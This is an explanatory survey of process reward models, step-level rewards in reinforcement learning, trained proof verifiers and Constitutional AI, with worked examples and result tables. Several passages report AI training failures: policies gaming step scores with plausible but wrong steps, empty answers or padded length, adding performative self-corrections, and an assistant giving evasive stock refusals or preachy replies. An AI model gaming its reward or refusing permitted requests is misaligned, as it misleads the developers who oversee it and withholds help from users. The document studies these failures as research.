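A judge model can label each step as correct or incorrect without relying on final answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues of the Qwen team compared this approach with rollouts in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once by rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set. They trained others on PRM800K and on *Math-Shepherd*'s public data. The best-of-8 column gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on seven mathematics benchmarks.

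| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, although there were fewer of them than of any other kind. On correct solutions to Olympiad problems, the model trained on Qwen's rollout labels recognised that there was no error only 41% of the time, compared with 97% for the model trained on judge labels. This fits the arithmetic above, since a completer that rarely solves a problem will give many sound steps a label of 0. On grade-school problems, which the completer can usually solve, rollout labels gave the best F1.

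Best-of-8 selection ranks the last three rows in the opposite order, but the differences are small, and a majority vote scored 66.2, higher than any of the reward models. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test is misleading for process reward models, because policies often reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and the test favours reward models that accept such solutions. They also found that many existing process reward models gave their lowest score disproportionately often to the final-answer step, which suggests that these models had largely turned into outcome reward models.

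To fix this, they kept a solution only if rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which retained about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this data did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The filter therefore reduces the amount of training data but offers little improvement over the judge alone, and it requires running both methods.

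Hard and soft rollout labels performed similarly on unfiltered data, but hard labels performed far better after filtering. One likely reason is that a soft label still reflects how difficult the problem is, even when both methods agree that the step is sound.

### Training without step labels or answers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use a language model's token probabilities to judge reasoning steps, without step labels or known answers. Given a proposed marking of the steps, they insert a plus sign after each step marked correct and a minus sign after the first step marked wrong, then measure the probability the language model assigns to those signs.

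Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 1 of the pens solution, 0.3 after step 2 and 0.4 after step 3. The possible markings then have these probabilities:

- First error in step 1: 0.1
- First error in step 2: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- First error in step 3: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16
- No error: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.11

The most plausible marking puts the first error in step 2. Judging each solution separately isn't very accurate, so the researchers join several marked solutions into one text, where the earlier solutions act as worked examples for the later ones. They use reinforcement learning to train a process reward model to propose markings that get a high joint score. The method needed a correction because the score could be misleadingly high when every solution had its error marked at the same position.

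With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the language model, the trained reward model averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. That is close to the Qwen team's result with judge labels and below their result with human labels. In a best-of-8 test, the trained model averaged 60.1, while nine supervised process reward models each averaged between 60.0 and 60.8. This is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that their model can compete with supervised ones, because almost every process reward model gets about the same score on that test.

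The training also relied more on human work than the name suggests. It used solutions from PRM800K with the labels removed, but OpenAI had selected most of them using known answers and a reward model trained on human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues did not test the method on unselected solutions. The method is most attractive in subjects with no answer key, where labelling by rollouts is impossible and expert marking is expensive.

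### Reasoning in writing before marking a step

A generative process reward model writes an analysis before it labels each step. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits the 2025 model GenPRM with introducing this approach and extends it to systems that retrieve documents, where each step must also agree with the retrieved text. Liu and colleagues describe several ways to train such models. GenPRM also writes and runs code to check a step. R-PRM learns from a stronger model's written judgements, and ThinkPRM learns from long chains of reasoning. StepWiser uses reinforcement learning, with labels based on how much each part of a solution changes the success rate of rollouts.

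*LeanPRM* combines written reasoning with labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean's formal language. It gets no feedback from Lean, because with feedback it would repair the mistakes that the researchers want to collect. Lean finds the first formal step that fails, and a second language model classifies the failure as a mathematical error or only a formal syntax error. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 steps, all labelled without human marking. The reward model learns from the prose alone.

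The labels are less exact than Lean itself. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 rejected steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 in each class to be sound. Many of these were probably correct steps whose formal versions had failed for technical reasons.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to write its reasoning, label every step and give an overall verdict. Its reward for a proof with an error is

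0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted) × (share of incorrect steps rejected) + 0.3 if the verdict is right.

Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the model rejects only step 6. It has accepted all of the correct steps and rejected half of the wrong ones, so it gets 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.65. Multiplying the two shares discourages the model from giving every step the same label, because that would make one share zero unless the first step was wrong.

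The table gives results from October 2026. The researchers prompted the commercial models without training them for the task.

| Model | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench, first error found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on *LeanPRM* | 74.9 | 47.4% |
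| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 42.5% |

In 2024, tests on ProcessBench showed that process reward models usually failed to generalise to harder problems and did worse than prompted language models, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). A small model trained on human labels from 2023 now nearly matches the best commercial models on this benchmark. The labels explain only part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which gave scores without first reasoning in writing, reached 56.5 with labels from the same dataset, but Qwen3-4B reached 74.3 with no training on steps. A stronger base model and written reasoning probably account for most of the difference, though nobody has separated their effects in a controlled test.

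PRMBench scores are much lower and vary less, and all four commercial models are within 1.5 points of one another. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be disagreements about which step counts as the first mistake.

The best training labels depended on what the model had to check. PRM800K's labels worked better for ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble PRM800K's own, while *LeanPRM*'s labels worked better for long proofs, with scores of 72.8 against 63.1 on Hard2Verify and 66.4 against 57.0 on IMO-GradingBench, two external tests of proof checking. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train on the same proofs with labels from a judge model, so the advantage could come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels. They did rule out better problem-solving as the explanation, because training the same model to solve problems raised its accuracy on them from 30.0% to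 47.5% but hardly changed its ability to check proofs.

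## Using step scores in selection, search and reinforcement learning

A process reward model gives a solution several scores, one for each step. To choose between complete solutions, a developer has to combine them into one, and the rule for doing so can decide which solution wins. Suppose two four-step solutions get these scores:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
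| A | 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Solution B wins by the minimum and by the product, but solution A wins if only the last step counts.

### Matching the rule to the labels

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the training labels mean. If each label records whether a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product of the scores estimates the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. The product also penalises length, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 while four weaker steps at 0.90 give 0.66. The minimum avoids this by using only the lowest step score. Under either rule, one mistaken low score can give a correct solution a low overall score, which Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) call brittle in *VeriGate*.

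Other labels already take the earlier steps into account. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained their model to predict whether all the steps so far were correct. The last score therefore covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count doubt about an early step again at every later step. The last score also suits labels from rollouts, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point. With those labels, solution A's jump from 0.40 to 0.97 means that its chance of reaching the right answer fell and then recovered, whereas with labels for individual steps, the same jump suggests a wrong step followed by a valid deduction from it.

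If several solutions reach the same answer, a developer can add up their scores and choose the answer with the largest total. Three solutions scoring 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would outweigh one scoring 0.9. Uesato and colleagues found this slightly better than taking the top-scoring solution, though it only works when software can tell that two answers match. With 96 solutions per grade-school problem, adding up scores gave a wrong answer 14.1% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a plain majority vote. Leaving the 30% of problems with the lowest scores unanswered reduced the error rate on the rest to 2.7%.

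### Searching step by step

Step scores can also guide a solution while the policy is writing it. In beam search, the system keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, scores the results and keeps only the best. It repeats this until the solutions are complete.

Suppose a problem takes four steps, the policy gets each one right half the time, and any mistake makes the solution wrong. Sixteen full solutions take 64 steps, and at least one is correct 64% of the time. The system could instead use those 64 steps to generate 16 candidates for each step, keeping one each time. With a perfect scorer, it would almost always succeed. But if the scorer picks a sound step only 85% of the time, the search succeeds just 52% of the time, because it can't go back and undo a bad choice. To beat sampling full solutions, the scorer must pick a sound step about 90% of the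 time, assuming that the developer can always recognise a correct full solution. Search is therefore worthwhile when solutions are long, mistakes are common and the scorer is reliable on unfinished work. Keeping several partial solutions makes a scoring mistake less harmful.

Published results on choosing after every step are mixed. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues got 1–2% more wrong answers this way than by choosing between full solutions. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, had more success by scoring each step on the chance of success plus a bonus for progress, which is how much the step changed that chance. Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and its next step lowers that to 55%, while another has a 30% chance and its next step raises it to 50%. Ranking by the chance of success alone favours the first, even though its latest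 step did harm. The bonus helps the search keep approaches like the second, which started badly but are promising.

They tested this on competition mathematics with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. At equal compute, beam search was over 8% more accurate than choosing between full solutions with an outcome reward model. They put the saving in compute at 1.5 to 5 times in their summary and at 5 to 10 times in their detailed results, so its exact size is unclear. Better scores explain part of the gain, because using the new scores only to choose between full solutions raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 4%. The search chose the final solution by its predicted outcome, without the progress bonus.

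### Right answers with faulty derivations

Uesato and colleagues ran the first full comparison of step and outcome feedback on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correct answers whose written derivation contains at least one mistake. To estimate trace error, people checked 200 problems per model.

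| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
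| Imitating human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final-answer error rates, but models trained on final answers alone reached correct answers through faulty reasoning far more often. In one case, the model multiplied 6 face masks by 2 because "there are 2 days in a day", and still got the right total of 12.

The trace error rates are rough estimates. The 19.8% figure averages two raters, and it would be 7.9% if both had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. The gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is therefore too small to favour the process reward model over the outcome reward model. The outcome model's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to check the steps than to work out the answer. They warn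 that its agreement with step labels may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step is more likely to lead to a well-rated result.

Accuracy is a poor guide for someone, such as a teacher, who cares how a model reached an answer. Among 1,000 correct answers, the system in the top row would give about 198 with faulty derivations, and the one in the bottom row about 35. A developer of a tutoring product should have people check the steps behind a sample of correct answers, and should use a reward model that has learned to recognise sound steps. If users need only the answer and can check it easily, outcome labels are more efficient. In this experiment, they took one to four tokens per question, while human-written solutions took hundreds.

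### Rewarding progress in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a reward for the final answer affects every token of a solution equally. Step scores could instead reward the steps that helped, but according to Setlur and colleagues, earlier attempts with automatically labelled steps improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%.

They blame the choice of reward. A step that restates the question is correct, and a capable model can still solve the problem after it, so it scores well on both correctness and chance of success. When they rewarded the chance of success as estimated with a strong model, the policy learned only to rephrase questions. A progress reward gives no credit for restating the question, because doing so doesn't raise the chance of success.

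The developer also has to measure progress with a model other than the policy. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover. Reinforcement learning on final answers already reinforces steps that raise the policy's own chance of success, so rewarding the same quantity adds nothing. The prover should have middling ability, because a very weak one fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step.

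A simple prover is the policy itself with several attempts. If the policy succeeds with probability q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. If a good step raises q from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of success with four attempts rises from 0.59 to 0.87, a gain of 0.28. With 32 attempts, the chance is above 0.999 both before and after the step, so the gain is close to zero. Four attempts also worked well for most policies in the search experiments.

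In reinforcement learning with 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies, progress rewards gave over 7% higher accuracy than an outcome reward model alone and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many training samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, so a developer doesn't need a stronger model to supply these rewards. After training, the smaller policy also solved some problems that it had failed in 256 attempts before training. Setlur and colleagues explain that the method reinforces useful steps even in solutions that reach a wrong answer, so the policy keeps trying more varied approaches.

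### PRIME: token rewards from outcome labels

A fixed step scorer becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and labelling new steps during training is too expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that needs no step labels. PRIME uses the implicit reward from direct preference optimization, r(y) = β log(π_φ(y)/π_ref(y)), but π_φ is a separate reward model instead of the policy, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. Training adjusts π_φ so that σ(r(y)) predicts whether the final answer is correct. Because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the reward splits into one term for each token. With β = 0.05, a token twice as likely under π_φ as under π_ref gets a reward of 0.035, and one a quarter as likely gets −0.069.

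Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and software checks the answers.
2. The system drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The reward model trains on the checked answers.
4. The policy learns from the token rewards and the answer check together.

Updating the reward model needs no extra labels, since training on outcomes requires the answer check anyway.

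Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. After 240 training steps, the model averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained with outcome rewards alone and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. Training with outcome rewards alone took 2.5 times as many steps to reach the same training reward, though each PRIME step also requires running and updating a second model. A reward model that they trained beforehand and then froze gave worse results.

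The token rewards come from a model trained to predict outcomes, so they don't directly measure whether a step is valid. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which describes this reward model, reports that also training it on step labels brought no improvement. PRIME also needs a way to check answers. For agents whose results aren't simply right or wrong, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) learns similar step rewards from comparisons between two attempts at the same task.

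### The case against step rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1, its reasoning model from January 2025, and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts its three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the reward model then needs retraining.

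Cui and colleagues add that a wrong step can be useful if it rules out an approach, so even perfectly accurate correctness scores might penalise productive exploration.

Later experiments support the worry about reward hacking. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using the product of its step scores as the reward, without checking its final answers. Its accuracy on grade-school problems was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% after training on final answers. On a set of hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely changed. The model had learned to write neatly numbered, plausible steps that led to wrong answers.

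Gadetsky and colleagues saw policies learn to give empty or nonsensical responses that still scored highly. This crude hacking disappeared when they replaced the human step labels with labels from their unsupervised reward model, but policies could still exploit the scores in other ways. According to *Reward Under Attack* (2026), researchers have studied such weaknesses much less in process reward models than in models that score whole responses.

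When the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can increase it by writing more steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE that uses the lowest step score instead. In solution A, PURE would credit the first three steps with 0.40 each and the fourth with 0. Adding a first step with a score of 0.99 would raise the sum from 3.30 to 4.29 but leave the minimum at 0.40.

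Any reward for written reasoning may also lead a policy to write whatever scores well, which would make the text a less faithful record of how the policy reached its answer.

Perhaps the strongest argument against step scores is that verifiable rewards have succeeded without them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that training on final answers raised models from poor scores to near the maximum on major answer-based mathematics contests within a year. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to judge its own steps, which would make a separate scorer less necessary. A developer with reliable answer checks and a policy that already solves some of the problems may find that a process reward model isn't worth the effort.

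### Combining step scores with an answer check

Verifiable rewards provide no learning signal when every attempt fails. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on such rewards, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If each response has a 10% chance of success, all eight responses in a group of eight will fail 43% of the time, leaving GRPO nothing to reinforce. For Agrawal and colleagues' smaller model, every response failed on 45.6% of competition problems, and on 39.9% even after a full pass through the training data.

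Their method, VeriGate, uses step scores only for those groups. If some answers are right and others wrong, the answer check alone determines the reward. If all are wrong, each step gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, and VeriGate compares these sums across the group. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 42.0% with ordinary GRPO to 43.6% with VeriGate. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 12%, which is the average of the relative gains on the six benchmarks. Most of that 12% comes from solving three problems instead of two on a 30-problem contest.

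VeriGate seems harder to exploit. On the hard problems, the policy trained on step scores alone averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training and 0.03 from a different one, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies answered under 2% of the problems correctly, so the higher score from the second reward model is the only sign that VeriGate's policy reasoned better there. A policy could also exploit VeriGate's summing rule by writing longer solutions. If every step scores 0.5, the first step gets 3.0 in a six-step solution but only 1.5 in a three-step one.

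Judging steps by the final answer also misclassifies many of them. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a judge model examine 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge rated 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with correct answers and 49.9% of the steps right in solutions with wrong answers.

One method uses rubrics to score individual steps. GPT-5 writes a rubric for each problem by comparing correct and flawed solutions and listing good moves, common errors and useful extras. During training, a judge model matches each criterion to the relevant step. The system compares each step's points with those of the same-numbered step in other attempts, then adds the result to the reward for the answer. The trained model averaged 72.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.0% when a rubric gave one score to the whole response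 and 67.3% for a strong method that used only outcomes. Without the comparison between attempts, accuracy fell to 56.8%.

Training with rubrics for whole responses had also led the model to correct itself repeatedly, because those rubrics gave points for visible checking. Its responses to contest problems contained an average of 25.4 self-correcting phrases, up from 0.9 before training. Step rubrics reduced the average to 14.8.

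In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) varied the balance between step and outcome rewards. They trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems. The step reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, so it needed no learned scorer.

| Reward | Correct answers | Valid derivations |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
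| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid derivations, although the paper's summary reports that they improved reasoning. The model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Adding a small outcome reward largely fixed this with little loss of accuracy. The derivation figures come from only 45 questions, and the method requires a worked solution to every problem. Still, the result is a reason for developers to keep some outcome reward even when their step labels are accurate.

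### Trained proof verifiers

Many proofs have no final answer to check, so Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a verifier that lists a proof's faults and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to a mathematician's. But it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether the faults were real, and multiplied the reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores.

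The policy learns to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the assessment's score. It receives 0 for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose faults it reports accurately, and 1 for a complete proof with an accurate assessment. The policy can therefore increase its reward by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

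As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the second model to confirm the faults it found. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest on which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

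This design addresses some of DeepSeek's earlier objections. The verifier scores whole proofs, so nobody has to define a step, and its written list of faults still shows where the reasoning failed. The verifier still has to be retrained, though automatic labels make that much less work. Shao and colleagues did not test a process reward model on the same proofs, so their results don't show whether scoring each step would have worked as well.

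## Writing a constitution and generating labels from it

DeepSeek could automate its proof labels because the faults in a proof are matters of fact. But harm is partly a matter of values, so a developer who wants a model to label harmful responses has to tell it which values to apply. A constitution sets out those values as written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method in December 2022, describing how Anthropic had trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm.

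Their earlier assistant had learned to give stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" because raters had rewarded them. Rewarding different answers would have meant collecting new labels. A short list of principles is also easy to read, while tens of thousands of labels are too many for anyone to summarise.

### Critique and revision

The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. In one example, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. The software then adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The model writes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. After a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model strongly advises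 against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

Each pair of critique and revision instructions counts as one principle. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and picked one at random for each of four successive revisions. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they added worked examples to the prompt.

The researchers ran this on 182,831 prompts, including 42,496 that people had written while trying to provoke bad behaviour. A language model had generated the rest. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and revised answers, leaving out the critiques. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's responses to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

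The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and the researchers saw little change in later ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In the fourth critique of an example about shoplifting, the model objected that talk of the law might be too intense for young children, though the request didn't mention children. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more visible, but a developer who doesn't need them can probably skip them to save computation.

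### Turning a comparison into a soft label

The second stage is ordinary RLHF, except that a model replaces the human rater for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to the wifi request. Another language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the two responses marked A and B, and one of 16 comparison principles drawn at random. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

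The feedback model doesn't have to write anything. The software reads the probabilities it assigns to the answers "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to 1. If they are 0.32 and 0.08, the soft label q is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair then becomes

−[q log σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)].

As with a split among raters, the best-fitting score gap is finite and equals ln(q/(1 − q)), or 1.39 in the example. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard labels of 0 or 1. They suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

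Having the feedback model reason in writing before it answered made large models better at picking the right response on 438 test comparisons. But the reasoning usually ends by naming the better response, so the model gives that response's letter a probability close to 1. This probability reflects only that the answer agrees with the reasoning, and is a poor measure of how clear the choice was. With q at 0.99, the loss pushes the gap between the two reward scores towards 4.6. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses.

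The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, raising anything below 40% to 40% and lowering anything above 60% to 60%. The best-fitting gap for a single pair is then at most ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Limits of 20% and 80% had helped slightly, and the tighter ones helped more. Since nearly all the original probabilities were extreme, most labels must have ended up at exactly 40% or 60%. Clamped labels therefore record which response won but almost nothing about the margin. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each pair and averaging the probabilities would recover some of that information, but would take several times as much compute.

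### Which labels remained human

Models supplied all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one for each prompt. The other 135,296 comparisons, about 43% of the total, were for helpfulness and came from people. Anthropic trained a single reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning, starting from the model fine-tuned on revisions.

The method also relied on human judgement in less visible ways. The model that wrote the first answers and the revisions had been trained on human helpfulness labels, and the researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples. The original form of Constitutional AI therefore replaces one kind of human label. Bai and colleagues expected that helpfulness labels could also be replaced, but left that for future work.

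### Results on helpfulness, harmlessness and evasiveness

Crowdworkers compared the models in open-ended conversations, making 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI labels were more harmless than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The model fine-tuned only on revisions was more harmful than the one trained on human harmlessness labels. Written reasoning made the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The models trained on AI labels were almost never evasive, and explained their objections to the wifi request and others like it.

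The comparison with human labels isn't quite fair, however. Anthropic had collected its human harmlessness labels under older instructions that led raters to reward evasive answers. For the new test, it told crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, so they marked the older method down for behaviour that its own labels had encouraged. The experiment shows that rewriting a few principles can fix a fault that would otherwise require new human labels, but not that a model labels harm better than people who have the same instructions.

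Over-optimisation appeared here too. Policies trained for too long became harsh, or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated responses. This seemed to help, though they judged it only by reading the outputs.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles made no significant difference to how harmless the revisions were. They expected a longer list to make the revisions more varied, which would give reinforcement learning a wider range of responses to explore, but they didn't measure this. In the labelling stage, drawing from 16 principles produced a noticeably more robust reward model than using the same principle for every comparison.

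When Anthropic launched its assistant Claude in 2023, it published a longer list of 58 principles, *Claude's Constitution*. Training again used one principle at a time. Anthropic reported that a broad principle, which asked for the most harmless and ethical response and ruled out toxic, racist, sexist, illegal or violent content, "worked remarkably well", while much longer and more specific principles tended to generalise worse. It gave no figures for either finding.

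Part of the reason may be that the software draws one principle at a time. If it draws the principle against giving specific legal advice for two refusals to help with the wifi, and neither gives any, the feedback model has nothing relevant to judge. A broad principle applies to nearly every pair. Specific principles are still useful for correcting a particular fault, and Anthropic added several against preachy or condescending answers after earlier models turned out judgemental.

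Random drawing also weights each principle by its share of the list. If all 58 were equally likely, the four about non-Western perspectives would be used for about 7% of the labels, and the 15 about matters such as an AI's desire for power or threat to humanity would be used for 26%. Adding a near-duplicate of an existing principle would increase that idea's influence, even if the developer didn't intend that. No principle can override another unless it is worded to do so. The reward model isn't given the principle behind each label, so its fitted score averages over the principles, which is a case of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied.

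### Who chooses the principles

Bai and colleagues called their choice of principles ad hoc and said a larger group should revise them. For the 2023 list, Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, the rules DeepMind had written for its chatbot Sparrow, and its own research. The public sources make the list easier to defend, but Anthropic acknowledged that the list still reflected its own choices.

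*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) cites *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) as an extension of Anthropic's method in which a broader public helped develop the constitution. In Coyne's terms, this gives the participants authority over the system's behaviour, whereas hired raters usually only extend the designers' judgement. But the participants' authority covers only the text of the constitution. A model still interprets each principle for a particular pair of responses, and the developer still decides how to combine the principles.

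### Recovering principles from existing labels

A developer who already has human comparisons can work in the opposite direction and look for principles that explain them. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads labelled pairs and proposes candidate principles. The software keeps a useful subset, and a model then tries to predict the labels on new pairs from those principles alone.

Clifford and colleagues tested this on three preference datasets with six language models, using constitutions of up to 30 principles. The recovered constitutions predicted 64.5% of held-out choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Even allowing for disagreement between raters, they probably leave out much of what drives people's choices.

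A principle can be judged by its coverage, the share of pairs it applies to, and its accuracy, how often it picks the human choice on those pairs. A principle that applies to 200 of 1,000 pairs and is right on 130 has 20% coverage and 65% accuracy. The ICAI+ procedure discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they succeed and fail. In a representative case it clearly raised coverage and moderately raised accuracy, but across all the tests the constitutions' accuracy in predicting labels rose by only one percentage point, to 65.5%. A principle can score well and still add nothing if others on the list already cover the same pairs. Constitutions with quite different content can predict the labels equally well, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that a constitution contains the raters' actual reasons.

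**Combining principles.** Suppose response A refuses the wifi request sternly, while B refuses it gently and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. A principle about discouraging crime favours A, and two principles about politeness and helpfulness favour B. A majority vote picks B, but a rule that puts crime first picks A. Constitutional AI draws one principle at random, which would give A a third of the labels over many similar pairs. A list of principles doesn't specify which rule to use. In the experiments, a language model that read the whole constitution agreed with a majority vote of the same principles on only 73.4% of pairs. ICAI+ raised this to 78.4% and brought the majority vote's accuracy to 64.6%, almost level with the language model's. With well-written principles, a developer can therefore use a majority vote, which anyone can inspect, and lose little accuracy.

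When two different models both marked a principle as relevant to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72% of the time. A single model repeating the task gave the same answer 80.5% of the time. One model's inconsistency could therefore account for most of the disagreement between models, but switching models adds about eight percentage points of disagreement. ICAI+ made no significant difference.

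The last two problems also affect constitutions that people write for training. Before generating labels in bulk, a developer can label a sample of pairs with two models and two ways of combining the principles. The constitution is too vague for the pairs whose labels change, and people should review those pairs before anyone trains on them.

### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a very different constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents it as a description of the company's vision for Claude's values and behaviour, with the reasons for it. The 2023 list gave instructions for choosing between responses, whereas the new text addresses Claude directly. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany describes it as mostly broad standards, with few clear-cut rules. One of the 2023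 principles favoured responses that avoid implying that an AI has any desire or emotion, but the new document applies words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" to Claude, and Anthropic thinks that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable.

According to its introduction, Anthropic's 2026 text, *Claude's Constitution*, "directly shapes Claude's behavior" and is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The document covers the company's main general-access models but not every specialised one, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may fall short of it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Lawfare that publishing the document lets outsiders see whether the company intended a bad behaviour or failed to train it away.

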